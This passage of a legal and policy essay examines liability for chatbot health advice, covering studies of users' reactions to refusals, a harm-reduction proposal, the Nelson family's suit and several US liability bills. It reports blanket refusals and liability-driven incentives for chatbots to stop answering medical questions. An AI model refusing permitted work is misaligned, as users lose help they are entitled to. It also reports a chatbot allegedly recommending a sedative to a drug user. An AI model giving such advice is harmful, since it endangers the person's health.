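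The closest study, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers mental health. It surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. One moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. Another was angry at first but later thought ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital. A third came to accept the refusal but "still felt like nobody could help me". These accounts show that people react differently, and that a referral is more useful to someone with care nearby. The sample of volunteers is too small to show which reaction is typical, and the study did not check what happened to the users' health.

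In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers, but these reactions do not show what people do next. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined chatbots' responses in 2,550 conversations in which users with suicidal thoughts kept declining outside help. After the user changed the subject, the chatbot recommended help again in about half of the conversations. The rate ranged from 1.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99.3 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so developers disagree about how long to persist. The study did not measure whether persistence gets people to a counsellor, so it cannot show which developers are right.

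A better study would randomly give some users a refusal and others a partial answer, then ask both groups a week later what they had done. Researchers could not ethically do this with emergencies, but they could with minor complaints. Until someone runs such a study, any estimate of *I*<sub>R</sub> is largely guesswork, and a court would have little basis for calling a refusal safe or dangerous.

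### The harm-reduction proposal

Harm reduction is a public health approach that accepts that some people will use drugs and tries to make it less dangerous for them. Needle exchanges are a familiar example. In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Etkin and Joralemon apply the idea to chatbots and call a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources". A fuller version of the proposal starts from the duties that courts have imposed on pharmacists, and would expect five things of a chatbot:

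1. It refuses only requests that create an acute danger, such as how much to take of a drug that is unsafe in combination with another.
2. It gives accurate information about interactions and the signs of an overdose.
3. It warns without scolding and tells the user where to get help.
4. It keeps only the data it needs for immediate safety.
5. It is open about being an AI system and about what it cannot judge.

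Under these rules a chatbot could explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, or how to use naloxone to reverse an opioid overdose, but not where to buy illegal drugs, how to make them or how to avoid the police. Independent auditors would check for needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, and publish the results in a standard form so people could compare companies.

The fourth rule responds to another effect of lawsuits, which is that a company that expects to be sued has a reason to record everything. People who avoid doctors because they fear a record may avoid the chatbot too. But if conversations are deleted, injured users often lose their best evidence, and the chatbot cannot detect that someone's drug use is getting worse. Samuel Nelson's parents rely on both points.

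Supporters of the proposal cite research that needle exchanges and naloxone save lives without increasing drug use. This makes the proposal plausible for chatbots but does not test it, because the research concerns clean equipment and an antidote, often provided in person by trained staff.

### Questions a chatbot should refuse

Most of the mental health workers Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referring people in crisis to a human professional. They admitted that a referral could feel like abandonment, but thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable to risk. A chatbot cannot see that a user is drowsy, slurring their words or breathing slowly. Even accurate information can make a dangerous plan seem under control.

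The formula for the million questions also covers refusals. Suppose users asked a million questions about how to combine certain sedatives. They would get $0.5 million in benefits and suffer $4 million in injuries if the chatbot answered, and suffer $2 million in injuries if it refused. Answering would leave society $3.5 million worse off and refusing $2 million, so refusing is better. A narrower reply that withheld the instructions, explained the danger and urged anyone with symptoms to get help might be better than either.

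In the Turner-Scott suit, Nelson's parents can argue that ChatGPT's early refusals were right and that OpenAI should have kept them. A supporter of harm reduction would reply that a refusal in January 2024 might only have sent Nelson to a forum with worse advice. Without evidence about what people like him do after a refusal, neither side can prove what would have happened if ChatGPT had kept refusing.

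The last conversation is easier to judge, because the alleged recommendation of a sedative for Nelson's nausea would be wrong under both approaches. Under the first of the five rules, ChatGPT should have refused to suggest the sedative. A refusal alone would have met that rule but might not have protected him. He had already taken kratom, and nausea can be an early sign that drugs are suppressing the nervous system. He needed someone to tell him to call for emergency help or a poison control centre.

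His parents can therefore win without persuading a court that chatbots should refuse every question about drugs. They allege that the chatbot failed twice that morning, by making the recommendation and by not advising him to seek medical attention. A refusal would have prevented only the first failure. A verdict based on both would give developers a reason to train chatbots to withhold such recommendations and tell users to seek medical attention. If the verdict were based on the recommendation alone, the easiest way for other companies to comply would be to stop answering questions about drugs.

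## Proposed rules for sharing the loss

A verdict for Samuel Nelson's parents would settle their case, but other developers would still be unsure what it required of them. Legislators could instead write a general rule. The main proposals differ in who gets compensated, how much a developer gains by testing or by refusing to answer, and how much the rule costs to administer.

### A federal product liability law

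The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A claimant could win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use.

The woman with the headache would no longer have to argue about whether her chatbot is more like a mushroom guide or a flight chart. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer would struggle to argue that nobody designed the chatbot to say "probably a migraine". Failing to test it on sudden headaches could count as careless design. If she had used the linked product, she could also claim that an advertisement about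 recognising urgent symptoms was a broken promise.

She would have four years to sue after discovering the injury and its cause, and could recover her lawyers' fees, which American claimants usually pay themselves. The bill would void terms of use that unreasonably limit liability, such as a $100 cap. It may not prevent forced arbitration, because it bans terms that restrict the claimant's choice of forum but does not mention arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause because the consumer law in question did not address the subject. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, would expressly bar forced arbitration and make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable.

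Jamie Lanphear, writing on Bexis's blog, objects that Durbin and Hawley put strict liability into a single category without saying what counts as a defect in software. This is the strongest objection for health advice, because a developer that cannot tell which answers are defective has a reason to make its system answer fewer health questions. Lanphear also calls the treatment of safety rules biased, because breaking one would make a product defective, while obeying one would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Test results would therefore help a developer show that it took care, but would never guarantee to protect it from liability.

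The bill would not solve the woman's causation problem, because the probability that the delay caused her injury would still be only 45 per cent. It also would not make refusing riskier. In the hospital case, a court would normally dismiss the hospital from the federal claim if the developer could be sued and could pay, but the hospital might still face a state malpractice claim.

### Malpractice liability for chatbots

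Besides extending malpractice liability to chatbots, DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove any section 230 protection for harmful AI-generated health content. They also want users to have a right to their own health conversations, and a system for reporting harm like the one for drug side effects. Both measures would help claimants under any liability rule by preserving evidence of what the chatbot wrote and showing whether the developer knew of similar injuries.

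Under a doctor's or nurse's standard of care, the woman could easily show that the advice was bad. She might also benefit from the loss-of-chance rule, which most courts limit to malpractice. She would then get $250,000 of a $1 million loss in a state that calculates awards by subtraction, but still nothing in California.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, explain why any such standard is hard to apply to software. They reject comparing an AI system with a doctor because the two reason differently. Comparing it with another AI system does not work either, because two systems might each recognise 97 per cent of patients with a certain cancer but miss different patients. One system's success with a patient therefore does not prove that the other was negligent. This objection is strongest for unusual cases, since Holm and colleagues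 expect good systems to agree about patients with all the typical features of a condition. It is weaker for a sudden headache that peaks within a minute, which is a textbook warning sign.

A developer would benefit from testing if it helped the chatbot meet the professional standard, but having the chatbot refuse to give health advice would still be safer for the developer. Claims would be expensive to litigate because many would need both medical and software experts.

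### Immunity in return for disclosure

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make developers immune from lawsuits over an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before release: a model card describing the system's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification containing its hidden instructions and the guidance given to people who grade its answers. The developer would also have to explain the system's known weaknesses to professionals, and update all this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

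The bill's sponsor, Republican Cynthia Lummis, argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals must check what an AI system tells them and take responsibility for their own advice. This explains why the bill's immunity does not cover consumer chatbots. A patient who could not sue the developer could still sue the doctor, but a free chatbot's user has no doctor to sue and would bear the whole loss if Congress extended the immunity to consumer chatbots. The immunity probably does not cover the hospital chatbot either, because no doctor or nurse uses it to advise the patient.

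The bill could still help consumers indirectly, because a company that sold one model to both doctors and the public would have to publish much of what a claimant's lawyer wants to see, including how graders scored advice about urgency. VentureBeat expected industry lobbyists to seek wider rights to redact these documents.

The strongest objection to the RISE Act is that it could leave even patients who have a doctor without compensation. Holm and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. In their example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows an AI system that she believes is more accurate than a cardiologist, and the patient is harmed. If a careful doctor would have made the same mistake, she was not negligent. Under the Act, the patient would then recover nothing from the doctor or the developer, even if the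 developer had published a test showing that its system often made that error.

### Immunity for passing a test

A safe harbour for consumer chatbots could instead require good results. For example, Congress could protect any developer whose chatbot passed an independent test of its advice on emergencies. In the earlier example, where $40 million of testing cuts injuries from 200 to 100, the developer would have a strong incentive to pay for the testing because passing would end its liability for the remaining 100, but the woman would get nothing if her chatbot had passed.

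The rule would work only as well as the test. ChatGPT Health sent every simulated stroke patient to the emergency department but usually didn't send the asthma patient there, so it could have passed or failed depending on which condition the examiners chose. They would need to keep the questions secret, change them often and retest after each important update. They would also have to count refusals and unnecessary referrals, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everybody to hospital.

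### Licensing an AI system as a practitioner

The Healthy Technology Act, which the Republican David Schweikert introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to clear or approve it. A licence to give health advice could work similarly. A medical board would examine the system, supervise its early use and suspend it if it performed badly.

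A licence would make it harder for the developer to deny offering medical care, so the woman would have a stronger malpractice claim. It might also bring the developer under California's cap on damages for pain and suffering. Developers would have to test thoroughly to get and keep the licence.

The main difficulty with licensing is that a developer can replace its model overnight, while a board examines a doctor on the assumption that she will be much the same next month. Boards would have to re-examine each important version, perhaps in 50 states, with staff who understand software as well as medicine. A compulsory licence could also greatly increase refusals, because any chatbot without one would have to stop answering medical questions. New York's S7263 could have a similar effect without offering developers a licence.

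### Compulsory insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, as drivers do. The European Commission left this requirement out of its abandoned AI Liability Directive. Insurance would make little difference to a claim against OpenAI, but it could determine whether someone injured by a small company's chatbot receives any money.

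Compulsory insurance would not help anyone without a valid claim, because a claimant would still need to prove causation and either a breach or a defect. Refusing medical questions would probably lower a developer's premium, and so would testing if the insurer could judge its quality. But insurers have few past claims on which to base premiums. If the law required cover that nobody would sell at a reasonable price, small developers would have to leave the market. Volunteers who publish open-weight models might ignore the requirement.

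### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues favour a system in which patients injured by medical AI claim from a fund. They would need to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful, but not who was to blame. New Zealand has run a compensation scheme for personal injuries since 1974. Injured people give up the right to sue, and a public body gathers the evidence and decides each claim, subject to appeal. From 1992 patients had to prove a medical error. After the government dropped that requirement in 2005, more people received compensation and the cost rose.

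Holm and colleagues limit their argument to systems that advise professionals. New Zealand's rules have a similar gap, since they cover medical injuries only when a registered health professional provided or directed the treatment. Asking whether the outcome was unexpected also suits the headache case poorly, because a bad outcome from a burst artery is not unexpected, with or without a chatbot.

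The American scheme for vaccine injuries is a better model. Congress created it in 1986, after a wave of lawsuits against manufacturers, and funds it with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each should appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it unless the government proves another cause.

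A table for chatbots could list emergencies and their warning signs. The woman would submit her conversation, which shows that she described a sudden, severe headache and that the chatbot did not tell her to go to hospital. Her medical records would show the diagnosis and the delay. She would not need to prove that the chatbot was a product or that anyone had been careless. If the table covered any failure to give emergency advice, she could claim even if the chatbot had refused to answer.

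Such a scheme is quicker but more expensive if claimants do not have to prove causation. In the earlier figures, the delay causes only 25 of every 55 bad outcomes among patients who wait a day. If delay of this kind caused all 200 injuries in the testing example, the fund would receive 440 claims. Paying each claimant $1 million would cost $440 million a year. The fund could instead multiply $1 million by the probability that the delay caused the injury and pay each claimant about $455,000. That would cost $200 million a year, or about 67 cents for each of 300 million users, before administrative costs.

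Critics of no-fault schemes say they weaken deterrence, and a flat levy would do so because a developer would pay the same whether or not it tested its chatbot. The fund could instead charge more to developers whose chatbots produced more claims, or recover its payments from those with badly designed systems, as Holm and colleagues suggest. Recovering payments would bring back some of the litigation the scheme was meant to avoid, although the injured person would already have been paid.

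### The headache case under each proposal

The table covers a case in which the woman used the free chatbot, lost $1 million and can show only a 45 per cent chance that the delay caused her injury.

| Proposal | What she receives | Developer's gain from testing | Developer's gain from refusing | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Nothing | Evidence of care, but no immunity | Large | High, because of lawsuits |
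| Malpractice liability | $250,000 in some states, nothing in California | Large if it helps meet the professional standard | Large | High, with two kinds of expert |
| RISE Act | Nothing, as under existing law | No change for consumer chatbots | No change | Low |
| Safe harbour for passing a test | Nothing | Large, for the conditions tested | Small if refusals count against it | Moderate, with repeated tests |
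| Licence | The same as for malpractice | Large, because it needs the licence | Large for unlicensed systems | High, with continuing supervision |
| Compulsory insurance | Nothing | A lower premium, if insurers can judge the tests | Probably a lower premium | Moderate |
| No-fault fund with proportional awards | $455,000 | Large only if the levy reflects claims | Small if the fund covers refusals | Low per claim, but many claims |

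If she could prove causation, she would recover $1 million under most of the liability rules, but she would still recover nothing under the test-based safe harbour if the chatbot had passed the test.

### The bills in late 2026

Neither main Senate bill had left committee by June 2026, according to BillTrack50 and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin and Lummis are both leaving the Senate.

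Newer drafts differ on state law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let states adopt stronger protections. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a September draft that also contains a duty of care but would override state AI laws. A federal duty would help the woman answer the developer's argument that it owed her none. The override could also end her existing state claims, depending on its wording.

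Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft concerns harm by AI agents, so it may do little for someone who received bad advice from a chatbot. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has promised a bill on attacks by AI agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party. President Trump's opposition to regulation makes these proposals harder to pass.

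### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of the disagreement between supporters of these proposals is about facts. Lummis expects professionals to catch an AI system's errors, while Holm and colleagues think they will miss many of them. Researchers could test this by inserting known errors into the advice that doctors receive in simulated cases. Durbin and Hawley's supporters say in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary that liability encourages companies to build safe systems. According to Lummis's bill, legal uncertainty slows the use of beneficial ones. Galasso and Luo's findings on medical devices suggest that both could be right.

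Better evidence would not settle whether compensation should depend on fault. Supporters of no-fault compensation think an injured person needs the money whether or not anyone was careless, and that the users who benefit from a chatbot should share the cost of its mistakes, while supporters of a negligence rule think a company that took proper care should not have to pay. The two sides could agree on every figure in the headache case, including the 45 per cent, and still disagree about whether the woman should receive $455,000 or nothing.

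People differ over how to weigh one user's injury against the help that other users would lose if chatbots became more cautious. Someone who can see a doctor tomorrow may accept more refusals from a chatbot than someone who cannot afford one, but if a legislature chose a strict rule, it would apply to both.
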